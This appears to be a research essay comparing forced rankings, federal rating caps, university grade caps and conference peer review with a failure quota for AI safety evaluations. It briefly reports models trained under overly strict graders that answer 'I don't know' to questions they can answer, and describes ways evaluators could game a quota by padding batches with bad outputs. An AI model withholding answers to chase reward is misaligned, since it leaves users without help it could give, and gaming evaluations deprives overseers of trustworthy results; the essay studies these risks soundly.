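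All the gains and losses in output depended on workers knowing the rule, seeing their grades and deciding how hard to work in the next round. In a typical safety evaluation, the outputs already exist when the grader starts, so no rule about verdicts can improve them. The findings can apply to safety evaluations only if the developer or, during training, the model responds to the results.

Workers in the experiment by Berger and colleagues tried harder because a good grade depended on beating the other two workers. Developers can also respond to a quota, by fixing the model or choosing easier tests, but a separate exact quota for each model creates no competition between them, because every developer reports the same failure rate. To create competition, an evaluator would have to pool outputs from several developers and fail the worst of the pool.

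Pooling would also create the problem that Loberg and colleagues found. A developer that told its rivals how to block a new kind of attack would help them out of the bottom group and hurt its own ranking. It is uncertain whether companies would withhold such information to protect their ranking, since they already have commercial reasons for secrecy and the experiments tested individuals, not firms. But sharing safety methods is valuable enough that even a small reduction in sharing could outweigh a modest gain in effort.

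The loss of effort that Marchegiani and colleagues found could also occur among AI developers. If a developer's outputs fail despite careful safety work, more of that work becomes harder to justify inside the company. A quota set above the true failure rate guarantees that some good outputs will fail, while a lenient grader never fails them.

Training makes a model's rewarded behavior more likely and its unrewarded behavior less likely, without the resentment or decision to work harder that a verdict can prompt in a person. Yet the models that Yue and Vance trained with overly strict graders behaved similarly to the participants in Rome. They stopped answering questions they could answer and said "I don't know" instead, while lenient verdicts did more limited harm.

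Under the strict graders, a model could earn more reward by abstaining from some kinds of question than by answering them. In Rome, working added the same €1.32 to a person's expected earnings under the severe and lenient contracts, so the difference probably came from how people feel about losing. Because the causes differ, the human experiment can't be used to predict how large the effect would be in a model.

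Findings about how raters behave do not depend on workers responding to the ratings, and Kusterer and Sliwka provide the cleanest evidence of this kind. Their workers had finished before any supervisor saw the results, just as a model has finished before a human grader reads its outputs. The findings probably mean that people who grade accurately in a trial may become lenient once a release depends on their verdict, at least if they care about whoever wants the release. Testing graders with nothing at stake could miss this entirely. A quota can be applied without knowing any of the correct verdicts, whereas paying graders for accuracy requires knowing some of them.

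Little of this psychology applies to an AI grader, because friendships at the company, stress and fear of a quarrel are not plausible reasons for its verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, AI graders became slightly more lenient when prompts mentioned consequences. This resembles the effect of bonuses on human supervisors, but the extra text may have caused it. If an AI grader scores outputs one at a time and someone then fails the lowest-scoring ones to meet the quota, the grader never faces a forced choice, so the loss of accuracy that Cardinaels and Feichter found has no obvious way to arise. It could arise if the grader saw the whole batch and had to name the failures itself.

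## Forced ranking in companies and the US civil service

Participants in the laboratory experiments worked under a forced distribution for eight or ten rounds, while employees may work under one for years, which gives them time to learn how to get around it. Real organizations are therefore a good place to look for gaming, but accuracy is hard to measure in them because employers choose the rule for their own reasons, often change other things at the same time, and rarely have an independent record of who deserved which rating.

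### General Electric and Microsoft

Jack Welch, the longtime head of General Electric, made forced ranking famous. The 2005 book *Winning* describes his "20-70-10" scheme, in which the top 20% of staff get the greatest rewards, the middle 70% get coaching, and the bottom 10% are the low performers. In *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for the US government, proposes to allow forced distributions for most federal staff. According to the proposal, Welch worried that supervisors failed to identify real differences in performance and so deprived employees of useful feedback.

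Welch defined the bottom group by both a relative standard (10% of the staff) and an absolute one (people who still fail to meet expectations after clear feedback and support). If only 4% of a department fits the absolute definition, a company that enforces the 10% makes the manager include people who don't fit it. OPM notes that Welch called the percentages illustrative, which would let the manager stop at 4%.

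Microsoft used a similar system for years and dropped it in November 2013. In 2012, the journalist Kurt Eichenwald had published an article in *Vanity Fair* based on interviews with current and former employees. One said that people on a team of ten knew from the first day that two would get a great review, seven a mediocre one and one a terrible one, however good they all were. Employees also said that strong engineers avoided working together because it would hurt their rankings.

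The Niskanen Center (2026), a policy organization in Washington, writes in its comments on OPM's proposal that both companies gave up forced ranking after long resistance from managers and employees. For General Electric, it cites an article about the end of the company's annual performance reviews, a much broader change.

Neither story shows how forced ranking affected performance. People who agree to talk about a company's decline probably have more complaints than their colleagues, and Microsoft had many other problems in those years. Its later recovery is also weak evidence, because the company got a new chief executive within three months of dropping the system and then changed much of its business.

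Some large technology firms have kept the idea. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would dismiss about 5% of its staff, chosen as the lowest performers. OPM lists Oracle, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Uber and Google as companies that have used forced distributions in recent decades, but does not mention there that Microsoft stopped. It also repeats an estimate, from a 2020 post on the blogging site Medium, that 30% of the 500 largest US companies use some form of forced distribution. The Niskanen Center accepts that some technology companies still rank their staff this way but calls the evidence that it works "thin at best".

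### How people get around a fixed share

A manager who must put someone in the bottom group can protect good employees by keeping or hiring a weak one. *Business Insider* reported in 2021 that some Amazon managers hired people they expected to dismiss, so that they could meet a turnover target without losing anyone they valued. Amazon denied hiring people in order to fire them. The target was for departures rather than ratings, but it gave managers the same reason to look for someone expendable.

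Two members of the public warned OPM about gaming when it proposed a forced distribution of ratings for the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career managers. The final rule, *Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025), describes their comments. One form of gaming was to give the lowest ratings to people about to retire, so that any dismissals would fall on employees who were leaving anyway. Another was to take turns. One commenter predicted an informal "just wait your turn" system, in which each executive would get a high rating every third year or so.

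These were predictions, and neither they nor the press reports about Microsoft and Amazon show how common such behavior is. But teams have clear incentives to take turns. It avoids conflict among people who all expect to stay for years, and nobody has to tell a colleague why he or she is worse than the others.

Rotation also produces the distribution the rule demands, so counting ratings can't detect it. Tracking individuals from year to year would reveal more. Suppose 30% of executives get a top rating every year. If the ratings were random, about 30% of this year's top-rated executives would get a top rating again next year. If the ratings reflected lasting differences in performance, the share would be well above 30%, and under strict rotation it would be close to zero.

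OPM accepted that gaming could happen without proper oversight and would demoralize the best performers. One commenter had suggested requiring agencies to report data that would reveal rotation. OPM declined because it trusted the boards that review executives' ratings. The president had ordered agencies to re-form these boards with members committed to enforcing the standards.

Gaming also limits how well simulations can predict what happens when firms dismiss their lowest-ranked staff. In Mead and Sibbing's simulation, no manager hired a weak employee to protect the rest of the team or gave a low rating to someone about to retire. A firm whose managers hire people just to dismiss them gets none of the simulated gains, even at the same dismissal rate.

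### The research behind the federal rules

OPM needed better evidence than company anecdotes, and it cited two kinds of research. One was the 2010 version of Berger, Harbring and Sliwka's paper on their laboratory experiment, which OPM used to show that a forced distribution can counter leniency. The Niskanen Center objects that OPM left out the paper's warning that a forced distribution may cause problems when employees are used to more liberal ratings. Federal employees are clearly used to such ratings.

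The other was a review by Wijayanti and colleagues of 41 articles published between 1960 and 2022. In OPM's summary, several studies indicated that forced distributions make ratings more accurate by removing leniency, and some found quick improvements in organizational performance. Others found discrimination, a sense of unfairness, and less willingness to help colleagues and share knowledge. OPM emphasizes the reviewers' conclusion that a carefully implemented system can raise satisfaction and reduce turnover. The Niskanen Center quotes another conclusion, that the risks tend to outweigh the benefits in jobs where people depend on each other's work.

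A cap on high ratings can correct a lenient average while the high ratings still go to the wrong people. To show that a cap makes ratings more accurate, a study has to compare each person's rating with their performance.

OPM also cited research suggesting that people judge others better by comparing them with each other than by rating them against a scale. This may well be true, but it supports comparing employees, not fixing the share who can receive each rating. A supervisor can rank twelve employees from best to worst and then decide that nine of them, or two, deserve a high rating. A grader of AI outputs could likewise compare them side by side and still judge each one against an absolute standard.

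In 1995, OPM had already proposed lifting its ban on forced distributions for most staff, but it kept the ban because critics persuaded it that forced distributions were incompatible with effective performance management. The Niskanen Center thinks OPM should have examined its own history more closely, and recommended trying forced ranking in pilot projects first, ideally with random assignment and independent evaluators.

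### Ratings before the caps

Federal performance ratings run from 1 ("Unsatisfactory" or "Unacceptable") to 5 ("Outstanding"), and a 3 means "Fully Successful". According to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), about 85% of senior executives received a 4 or 5 between 2010 and 2013, 92% in fiscal year 2016 and 96% in 2023. OPM has now limited the share of 4s and 5s for both executives and other staff.

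| | Senior executives | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 4 or 5 before the cap | 96% (2023) | 64.4% (2022–2024) |
| Rated below 3 before the cap | under 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Cap on ratings of 4 and 5 | 30% | 40% |
| Share of the earlier high ratings that must go | at least 69% | at least 38% |

The last row is calculated from the other rows and assumes the earlier pattern would have continued. The figures for other staff cover only those rated on a five-level scale. Among other staff rated on a four-level scale, which has no level 2, almost 90% received a 4 or a 5 in 2024, so a 40% cap would remove more than half of their high ratings.

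In its final rule for general staff, as quoted in FEDmanager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*, OPM says that supervisors inflate ratings to avoid confrontation or because their own managers don't support them. In its proposal, OPM also said that supervisors have reason to be generous because employees can challenge a rating through their union.

OPM's most striking example is the Department of Veterans Affairs, where 80% of senior executives received one of the top two ratings in 2014, during a national scandal over mismanagement and manipulated waiting times. OPM also cites a 2024 survey in which only 47% of federal employees agreed that their unit recognized differences in performance in a meaningful way, the lowest result for any question. It makes a weaker argument when it contrasts employees' high opinion of their own units with the public's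 low trust in government. Many people distrust the government because of its politicians or policies, so their distrust is weak evidence of how well a particular office processes claims.

Some commenters replied that senior executives get high ratings because agencies select them so carefully. OPM answered that performance varies even within elite groups. It does, but almost everyone in a group whose performance varies a lot can still exceed the standard, just as a very safe model's outputs can differ in quality while nearly all of them pass.

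The survey results and the Veterans Affairs case still make leniency the most likely explanation for most of the 96%. But nobody can work out from that figure whether the right share is 30%, 50% or 70%. If half of the executives deserve a 4 or a 5, a 30% cap denies those ratings to at least 40% of the people who deserve them. If only 20% deserve one, the cap leaves room for a third of the high ratings to go to the wrong people. OPM has good evidence that the ratings are too generous, but it would need to know by how much to set the cap correctly.

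### How the caps work

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lifted the ban on forced distributions for senior executives in September 2025. From the end of fiscal year 2026, agencies with at least five career executives may give no more than 30% of them a rating of 4 or 5, according to OPM's *Issuance of Regulations on Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025). The president can waive the limit for an agency by certifying that its executives did outstanding work. Politically appointed executives are exempt because commenters feared that political appointees would take the few high ratings from career staff.

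The 30% limit on high ratings is stricter for small agencies. An agency with five executives can give only one high rating, or 20%, because 30% of five is 1.5.

For most other employees, the ban ended on August 6, 2026, as OPM director Kupor announced in a July memo, *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate* (2026). In September, OPM capped high performance ratings for them at 40%. It called the limit "a ceiling, not a target" and said a smaller group of high performers should mean bigger bonuses for each, according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026).

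Agencies can easily come to treat a cap on high ratings as a target. An agency that gives high ratings to only 25% of its staff leaves bonuses and promotions for people elsewhere, and its managers have to explain this to their employees. Bigger bonuses also make each rating matter more. In Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, supervisors became more generous when a worker's pay depended on the rating. The cap limits how many people can benefit from that generosity, but supervisors still choose who they are, so a favorite may now gain more at a colleague's expense.

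OPM's *Changes to Performance Management*, a template that agencies can use to brief their employees, describes the steps for applying the cap. The supervisor first gives each employee a preliminary rating without regard to the cap, then ranks the employees from best to worst. A panel of senior staff, rather than individual supervisors, then compares the rankings and the evidence across units and assigns final ratings that fit within the cap.

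Agencies apply the limits to groups larger than a team, so employees are not supposed to compete within their own teams. This should reduce forced errors and weaken the incentive to withhold help from teammates, which was damaging in the experiments by Loberg and colleagues. But the panel members know less about each employee than the supervisor does. If they rely on written accomplishments, employees who describe their work well may have an advantage, as they did in Cardinaels and Feichter's study.

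If agencies keep the preliminary ratings, which record what supervisors thought before the cap, a researcher could see whose rating the panel lowered and whether those people had performed worse. Over time, however, supervisors may inflate the preliminary ratings to improve their employees' chances before the panel.

OPM also stopped employees from challenging their ratings through union grievance procedures, although existing agreements remain valid until they expire. One of its reasons was that an arbitrator would see only the individual employee and not the wider workforce with which that employee was compared. Relative standards do create this difficulty, since the same file might justify a 4 one year and a 3 the next. The American Federation of Government Employees, a large union, complained that the new system would rate people against one another and not on their ability.

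### The first accounts

Some agencies seem to have limited high ratings while the ban was still in force. In December 2025, *NPS to bosses* (Richards, 2025) reported that the National Park Service had downgraded some employees' ratings under guidance from the administration. A Park Service employee told National Parks Traveler that supervisors had received unwritten instructions to limit the number of people rated above 3.

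State Department officials had to redo performance reviews they had already submitted. An anonymous foreign service officer quoted in FEDmanager's *State Dept Orders Do-Over on Submitted Performance Reviews* described pressure on junior officers to accept lower scores so that more high scores would be available for senior staff. If that is right, the department rationed high scores partly by rank, which would have made its score distribution look stricter without making it a better guide to performance.

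In October 2026, *‘It’s The Price is Right’* (Wagner, 2026) reported a similar claim about US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles visas and citizenship applications. A whistleblower said that USCIS had imposed a forced distribution on its 2025 ratings, months before the government lifted the ban. The article's headline describes the ratings as artificially deflated.

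The other reports from that month concern the new caps. *'A rushed and complicated system.'* (Heckman, 2026) described managers playing a numbers game, employees who felt uninformed about the new limits, and a risk of setting teammates against each other. Six days later, *IRS says it needs top performers* (Heckman, 2026) covered a division of the Internal Revenue Service that had reassigned employees to deal with backlogs. The division warned its staff against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" if they received lower ratings that year.

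This warning suggests that managers expected lower ratings to reduce effort. That expectation fits the experiment by Marchegiani and colleagues, in which people were less willing to work when good work often went unrewarded. But the warning is evidence only of what managers feared, and the employees may have worked as hard as before.

Reports this early can establish that particular incidents occurred, such as an instruction to lower ratings or a complaint about one. They can't show how common these incidents were, because satisfied employees have little reason to call a reporter and supervisors who find the caps useful may prefer to stay quiet. They also can't show whether the lowered ratings were wrong. If leniency was as widespread as OPM believes, many people who deserved a 3 had become used to a 5, and a correct rating would seem unfair to them.

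Agencies have tried to change what the ratings mean as well as how many people get each one. A July 2026 memo to NASA staff, published by NASA Watch, said that a 3 would now be the "rigorous baseline of excellence" for the majority, and that "Level 3 is not average" and is not a C grade. If employees come to believe this, they may resent a 3 less. But the memo also announced, before the rating year was over, that most of them would get a 3.

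### What ratings data could show

The next figures will almost certainly show far fewer high ratings, but that will only be evidence that agencies obeyed the caps. A 40% cap reduces the share of high ratings to 40% whether panels choose the best employees, the most senior ones or employees at random.

The first year's ratings are also unlikely to reveal much about effort. The 40% figure became public in late September 2026, just before the fiscal year ended on September 30. Employees had known since February that OPM wanted to limit high ratings, but they had done almost all of the year's work before the number came out. Any change in how hard people work should show up later.

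If USCIS and the Park Service had already pushed ratings down in 2025, comparing later ratings with that year's would also understate the effect of limiting high ratings at those agencies. The government applied the caps to all agencies at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. The pilots that the Niskanen Center proposed would have provided one.

Researchers could still run more useful tests. They could check whether the final ratings predict objective results, such as error rates in processing claims, better than the preliminary ratings do. They could compare offices where the cap forced many changes with offices that were already below it, though the two groups probably differ in other ways too. They could also follow executives over several years to see whether the top ratings rotate among them.

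### A cap on high ratings and a quota of failures

The federal rules, including the one for senior executives, don't require anyone to fail. OPM's template for employees says there is "no quota on the remaining levels", and a post on the OPM website says the agency neither requires nor suggests a forced distribution at the bottom of the scale.

OPM had also complained that supervisors rarely identify poor performers, and the caps do little about that. If general staff fill the 40% cap and 0.5% still receive a rating below 3, the share rated 3 rises from about 35% to 59.5%. That group would include many people who would previously have received a 4 or a 5, along with any poor performers whose supervisors didn't want to fail them. The caps therefore make it easier to identify the best performers but harder to identify the worst. From fiscal year 2027, OPM is also abolishing the rating of 2,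 so a supervisor who thinks an employee is slightly below standard must choose between a 3 and the lowest rating.

A cap on top ratings also doesn't move the line between pass and fail. Some federal employees, such as seasonal workers and teachers, may still be rated only pass (equivalent to a 3) or fail (a 1), so the cap doesn't affect them. The federal caps will therefore not be a direct test of a failure quota, whatever their results.

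They also cause milder mistakes than a failure quota would. An executive who deserved a 5 but gets a 3 is still officially rated as successful, and agencies may pay a 5% bonus for that rating, whereas a sound output that fails a safety evaluation counts as evidence that the model is dangerous. Companies that put a fixed share of staff in the bottom group are a closer comparison, though the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal.

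AI outputs can't react to a quota the way employees do, but the people who run the evaluation can still game it. Several of the tricks used in forced ranking have close equivalents in AI evaluation.

Hiring someone to fill the bottom place corresponds to adding bad outputs. A 5% quota on 100 outputs requires five fails. If a developer adds six very bad outputs, the quota on the 106 outputs is still only five or six, and the grader can fill it without failing any of the original 100. Giving low ratings to people about to retire corresponds to failing the outputs of a model that the developer is about to withdraw, if the quota covers several models. An evaluator with several clients could also rotate bad results among them. All three tactics would satisfy the quota, so checking only the number of fails would not reveal them.

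## Curved grades and fixed acceptance rates

Some universities limited high grades long before the US government capped high ratings, so researchers have had time to measure the effects. The best evidence comes from Wellesley College, a women's college near Boston, because its limit forced only some departments to change their grading.

### Wellesley's limit on average grades

From autumn 2004, Wellesley's teachers had to keep the average grade at or below 3.33, a B+, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. A professor with an unusually good class could exceed the limit by writing to the administration to explain why.

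The sciences, mathematics and economics already graded below the limit, while most of the humanities and other social sciences graded above it. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, used the first group as a comparison. They measured how much each outcome changed in the affected departments and subtracted the change in the unaffected ones. The result is the effect of the limit, provided nothing else affected the two groups differently.

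| Outcome in affected departments | Change relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Average grade | down 0.17 points |
| Share of straight A's (29% before the limit) | down 14 percentage points |
| Share of B+, B and B− | up 17 percentage points |
| Share of C− and below | no clear change |
| Enrollment in the limited courses | down nearly a fifth |
| Students majoring in the subject | down more than a quarter |
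| Students who "strongly recommend" the teacher | down 5 percentage points |

The estimated effect on grades may be slightly too small. In 2003, Wellesley made students decide earlier whether to take a course without a letter grade. Students had used this option mostly in the strict departments, so more weak results then counted there, which would have lowered grades in those departments, the comparison group.

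A limit on the average grade lets teachers choose whose grades to lower. Butcher and colleagues found that teachers mostly turned A's into B's, and found no sign that they gave a few students very low grades to protect other students' A's.

It is harder to tell whether the new grades were more accurate. Grades fell by about 0.3 points among students who had arrived with the lowest test scores, nearly twice the average drop. Generous grading may have hidden real differences between students, in which case the limit made grades more informative. But Butcher and colleagues also suggest that pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse. An independent test of what students had learned could have distinguished between the two explanations.

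Students also moved away from the affected departments. The limit was probably the cause, because enrollment in advanced courses, which it didn't cover, showed no such drop. The table overstates the loss somewhat, because a student who switched from an affected department to an unaffected one widened the enrollment gap between them twice, by leaving one and joining the other.

Developers who pay for outside evaluations could react the same way. If only one evaluator adopted a failure quota, some of its clients would probably switch to a competitor. The lower teacher ratings suggest that clients who stayed would also be less satisfied. A quota would be easier to sustain if every evaluator adopted it, which is also the main argument for a university-wide cap on grades.

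### Princeton's target

In April 2004, Princeton's faculty agreed that A+, A and A− together should make up no more than 35% of course grades and no more than 55% of grades for independent work. The university's president explained in *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies* (Eisgruber, 2013) that the target applied to each department over time, not to individual courses.

Princeton University reported that the share of these grades in courses fell from 47.9% in 2002–03 to 46.0% the next year and 40.9% in the first year of the policy. The share then stopped falling, and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Fresh Look at Grading* put it at 41.8% in 2010–13, still well above the target.

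Part of the drop came before the policy took effect. *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (Princeton University, 2014) reports that the committee that later reviewed the policy attributed this to teachers' greater awareness of the issue. *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a similar drop at Harvard, where the share of straight A's fell from 60% to 53% in the autumn of 2025. Harvard had no cap then and had only urged teachers to grade more strictly.

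The target probably helped keep grades down afterwards. Princeton's share of A-range grades stayed near 41%, while straight A's at Harvard rose from 24% in 2005 to 40.3% in 2015, according to Harvard's Office of Undergraduate Education. Princeton abandoned its target in 2014, and by 2024–25 two thirds of its course grades were in the A range, according to the Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025*. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because it covers only two universities and they count A's differently. Princeton's grades might also have risen with the target in place.

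The review committee found no measurable harm to students' chances of getting jobs, fellowships or places in graduate school. It objected that students felt they were competing for a limited supply of A's and that potential applicants feared Princeton would not reward good work. The committee's chair, the engineering professor Clarence Rowley, said students had described classmates who withheld help for fear of losing an A, according to WHYY's *Princeton nixes suggested limit on ‘A’ grades*. Loberg and colleagues saw the same behavior in their chatroom experiment.

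Many people at Princeton believed that only 35% of each class could get an A. The policy set no such limit, but students who believed it did had the same reason to compete as they would under a strict quota. Similarly, if an evaluator announced that about 5% of outputs should fail over a year, graders might look for one failure in every batch of 20.

In 2014 the faculty replaced the target with standards written by each department. Rowley told Cipriano that the committee may have been "overly optimistic" about the departments' ability to control inflation. Removing the target reduced one source of pressure but left lenient teachers with little reason to change.

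### Harvard's extra four A's

Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 to cap the number of A grades in each course at 20% of enrollment, plus four. The cap starts in autumn 2027 and doesn't apply to A-minuses, according to *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

The extra four A's matter most in small classes, where the share of excellent students varies a lot by chance. The last two columns show how often more students would deserve an A than the rule allows, assuming each student independently has a 20% chance of deserving one.

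| Class size | A's allowed | Share of the class | Too few A's under a plain 20% cap | Too few A's with four extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 37% | 1% |
| 50 | 14 | 28% | 42% | 6% |
| 100 | 24 | 24% | 44% | 13% |

The four extra places almost eliminate the problem in a seminar of ten and reduce it considerably in a lecture course of 100. They also make the cap much looser overall. Its supporters expect about a third of all grades to be A's, rather than a fifth.

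The calculation assumes that every class draws from the same pool of students. The Harvard Crimson's editorial board objected in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that Harvard's hardest mathematics and physics courses attract students who are already exceptional. If half the students in such a class of 50 deserved an A, 25 would qualify but only 14 could receive one. The four extra places allow for chance differences between classes, but not for a class that is stronger than the others.

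A failure quota could include a similar allowance by requiring four fewer fails. A 10% quota would then require six fails from a batch of 100 and none from a batch of 40. But anyone who could split the work into batches of 40 would never have to fail anything. At Harvard, one course of 100 students can award 24 A's, whereas ten seminars of ten can award 60 in total.

Many of the lost A's will probably become A-minuses. If A's fall from 60% of grades to a third, more than a quarter of all grades have to change, and A-minus is the nearest grade without a limit. Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A’s*, describes a plan for a large course on happiness in which exams keep the number of top marks within the cap, but everyone who does excellent work can still get an A-minus. An A in that course would depend partly on a student's rank, and an A-minus on the quality of the work. This is sensible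 because rank affects only whether a student earns an extra distinction, not whether the work passes.

Courses can also avoid the cap by grading students only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) reports that some arts courses are considering giving up letter grades, while others are replacing impressions with more concrete measures of performance. More concrete criteria could improve grading even if the cap never affected a grade, but they could also lead teachers to reward whatever is easiest to count.

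Enforcing a limit on A's may itself cause errors. The Daily Princetonian (2026) reported a proposal to convert all of a course's A's to A-minuses if the teacher exceeds the limit. The best student in the class would lose an A because the teacher gave too many other students A's.

The cap has no results yet, and Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* says the faculty will receive a review after three years. Without a group of unaffected courses like Wellesley's, it will be difficult to tell from grades before and after 2027 what the cap itself changed. Harvard's A's were already falling before the vote, and the dean of undergraduate education has encouraged teachers to follow the cap a year early.

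### Whether a curve makes students work harder

Under a curve, extra work improves a student's grade only if it moves the student past someone else. If everyone studies five more hours and the ranking stays the same, the grades don't change, even though the students have learned more.

The incentive is strongest for students near the cutoff. In a class of 100 with 24 A's, a student who expects to finish 23rd or 26th has more reason to work harder than one who expects to finish third or 80th. Berger and colleagues found that a forced distribution raised output by about 6%, but their experiment grouped workers of similar ability, so almost everyone was close to a cutoff. The effect could be smaller in an ordinary class.

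Students can also respond by choosing different courses. In 2014, Wellesley made first-semester courses pass/fail for new students, though teachers still recorded letter grades. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2024) found in *Making the (Letter) Grade* that students shifted toward science and mathematics courses, where grading is stricter. This suggests that strict grading deters students from a subject mainly when the grades count. A curve can therefore appear to improve a course only because less confident students stop taking it.

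Workloads can increase without a curve. The time Harvard students reported spending on coursework rose between 2023 and 2026, according to an analysis of about 130,000 course evaluations in The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026). In a course on sleep, the reported time outside class rose from about two hours a week to nearly four. If the hours keep rising after 2027, people may credit the cap for a change that began before it.

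### Pass marks in licensing exams

Boards that examine doctors and other professionals once relied more heavily on relative pass marks, for example by failing everyone who scored more than a certain distance below the average. Many have since adopted absolute pass marks, because a license is meant to show the public that its holder can do the job. Under a relative mark, a candidate who knew enough to pass one year could fail in another because the other candidates were stronger.

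The Angoff method is a common way to set an absolute pass mark. Experts estimate, for each question, the probability that a barely competent candidate would answer it correctly. Their estimates are averaged for each question, and the sum of these averages is the pass mark. If the estimates average 0.62 on an exam of 100 questions, the mark is 62. When a later exam is harder, the experts should give lower estimates, so the mark falls while the required level of competence stays the same.

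This doesn't guarantee strictness, since experts who imagine too weak a candidate will set the pass mark too low. But other experts can challenge the estimates question by question, which they can't do with a rule that 10% must fail, because the 10% isn't a claim about what any candidate needs to know.

A safety standard has the same purpose as a license. If the pass mark depends on the batch, a developer can't tell whether an output that passed was safe or only safer than the others.

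Absolute standards can also become relative without a formal change. Princeton reserves the A+ for work of extraordinary merit and requires teachers to explain how a student's work meets that standard. According to the Office of the Dean of the College, some teachers instead give the A+ to the top few percent of their class because ordinary A's have become so common.

### Two committees judging the same papers

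None of these grading policies shows whether a second teacher would have given the same students the top grades. Peer review offers better evidence. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice had two independent committees judge a random tenth of its submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyzes the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 one.

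| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Rejected by both, or withdrawn | 101 | 580 |
| Chance that the other committee turned down an accepted paper | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed on about three quarters of the papers, mainly because they rejected most papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both committees in 2021 had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of all papers instead of 23.0%, so the reviews contained real information.

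Many disagreements were about papers near the acceptance cutoff. In 2021, the organizers asked the senior reviewers of disputed papers what had happened, and received answers for only about half of those papers. In 48% of the responses, the reviewers said the paper was borderline. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

Other disputes arose because one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. The conference normally accepted a paper reviewed by both committees if either one wanted it, but it rejected four such papers because the other committee had found a fatal flaw. A safety evaluation could make a similar exception and fail any output in which one grader finds a confirmed danger, however well the output ranks.

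Beygelzimer and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the 2021 conference had been more or less selective.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Same figure for random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 89% | 97% |
| All accepted papers except borderline ones | 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
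| Papers actually accepted | 22.7% | 51% | 77% |
| Accepted papers plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

At the strictest cut, the committees chose 29 and 25 papers and had only three in common, which is barely better than chance. This may be partly because the choices also depended on how many people a paper would interest. Still, the results suggest that selecting a very small share from one end of a ranking can be highly arbitrary, even when the ranking as a whole is informative.

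A failure quota of 3% also selects a small share, but from the bottom, where selection may be more reliable. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 review scores with the papers' later citations. The scores had no detectable relation to citations among accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05) and a weak one among rejected papers (0.22). Citations are a crude measure of quality, but reviewers seem to have been better at recognizing weak papers than at choosing between good ones. AI outputs with obvious failures could be similarly easy to find, but once those had been failed, any further failures needed to meet the quota would be arbitrary.

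### What the experiments leave open

The fixed acceptance rate does not explain all of this disagreement. The two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55 in 2014 and just under 0.6 in 2021. With scores that noisy, the committees would also have disagreed on many borderline papers under an absolute cutoff set at the same score. Neither experiment included a committee that could accept as many papers as it liked, so neither can show how much the fixed rate added to the disagreement.

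The acceptance rate wasn't completely rigid either. *The NIPS Experiment* (Price, 2014) reports that each committee in 2014 had a target acceptance rate of 22.5%, but the two committees accepted 43 and 44 of the 166 duplicated papers, or about 26%. They could exceed the target on these papers because it covered all the papers a committee handled, and the committees didn't know which ones were duplicates.

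A stable acceptance rate also doesn't prove that anyone is enforcing a quota. NeurIPS accepted about 25% of submissions in both 2014 and 2025, while submissions grew from 1,678 to 21,575. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) says that the conference accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold, and that space played a negligible role compared with scientific merit.

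The rating scale may help explain the stability. In 2014, NeurIPS told reviewers to make absolute judgments and not to balance high scores with low ones, but it defined an 8 as a paper in the top half of accepted NeurIPS papers. Reviewers who followed that definition had to compare each paper with papers the conference usually accepted, so the standard could shift with the submissions. A safety rubric would have the same weakness if graders had to judge whether an answer was "better than a typical model's."

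A more informative experiment would add two committees that share a written standard and have no target rate. If they agreed with each other more often than the two quota committees did, the fixed rate would have caused some of the quota committees' disagreement. Agreement still wouldn't prove that the decisions were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references.

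Simulations give some idea of what better information would achieve under a fixed acceptance rate. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) presents a model of peer review that reproduces the disagreement in both experiments. In the model, a paper that ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% has a 74% chance of acceptance with three reviews. With eight reviews, the chance rises to 90%, but reviewing takes nearly three times as much of reviewers' time.

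Coarse scores make the cut even more arbitrary. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) also simulated ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, using its first-round ratings for 2027. Each paper in the model has about three reviews on a four-level scale, and the top 32% are accepted. About 17% of papers score above the cutoff and 21% score exactly at it, so nearly half of the accepted list comes from tied papers, which the model chooses at random. Only 47% of the list would be accepted again by new reviewers, compared with 32% if every choice were random. At the real conference, senior reviewers can use discussion and written comments to break ties.

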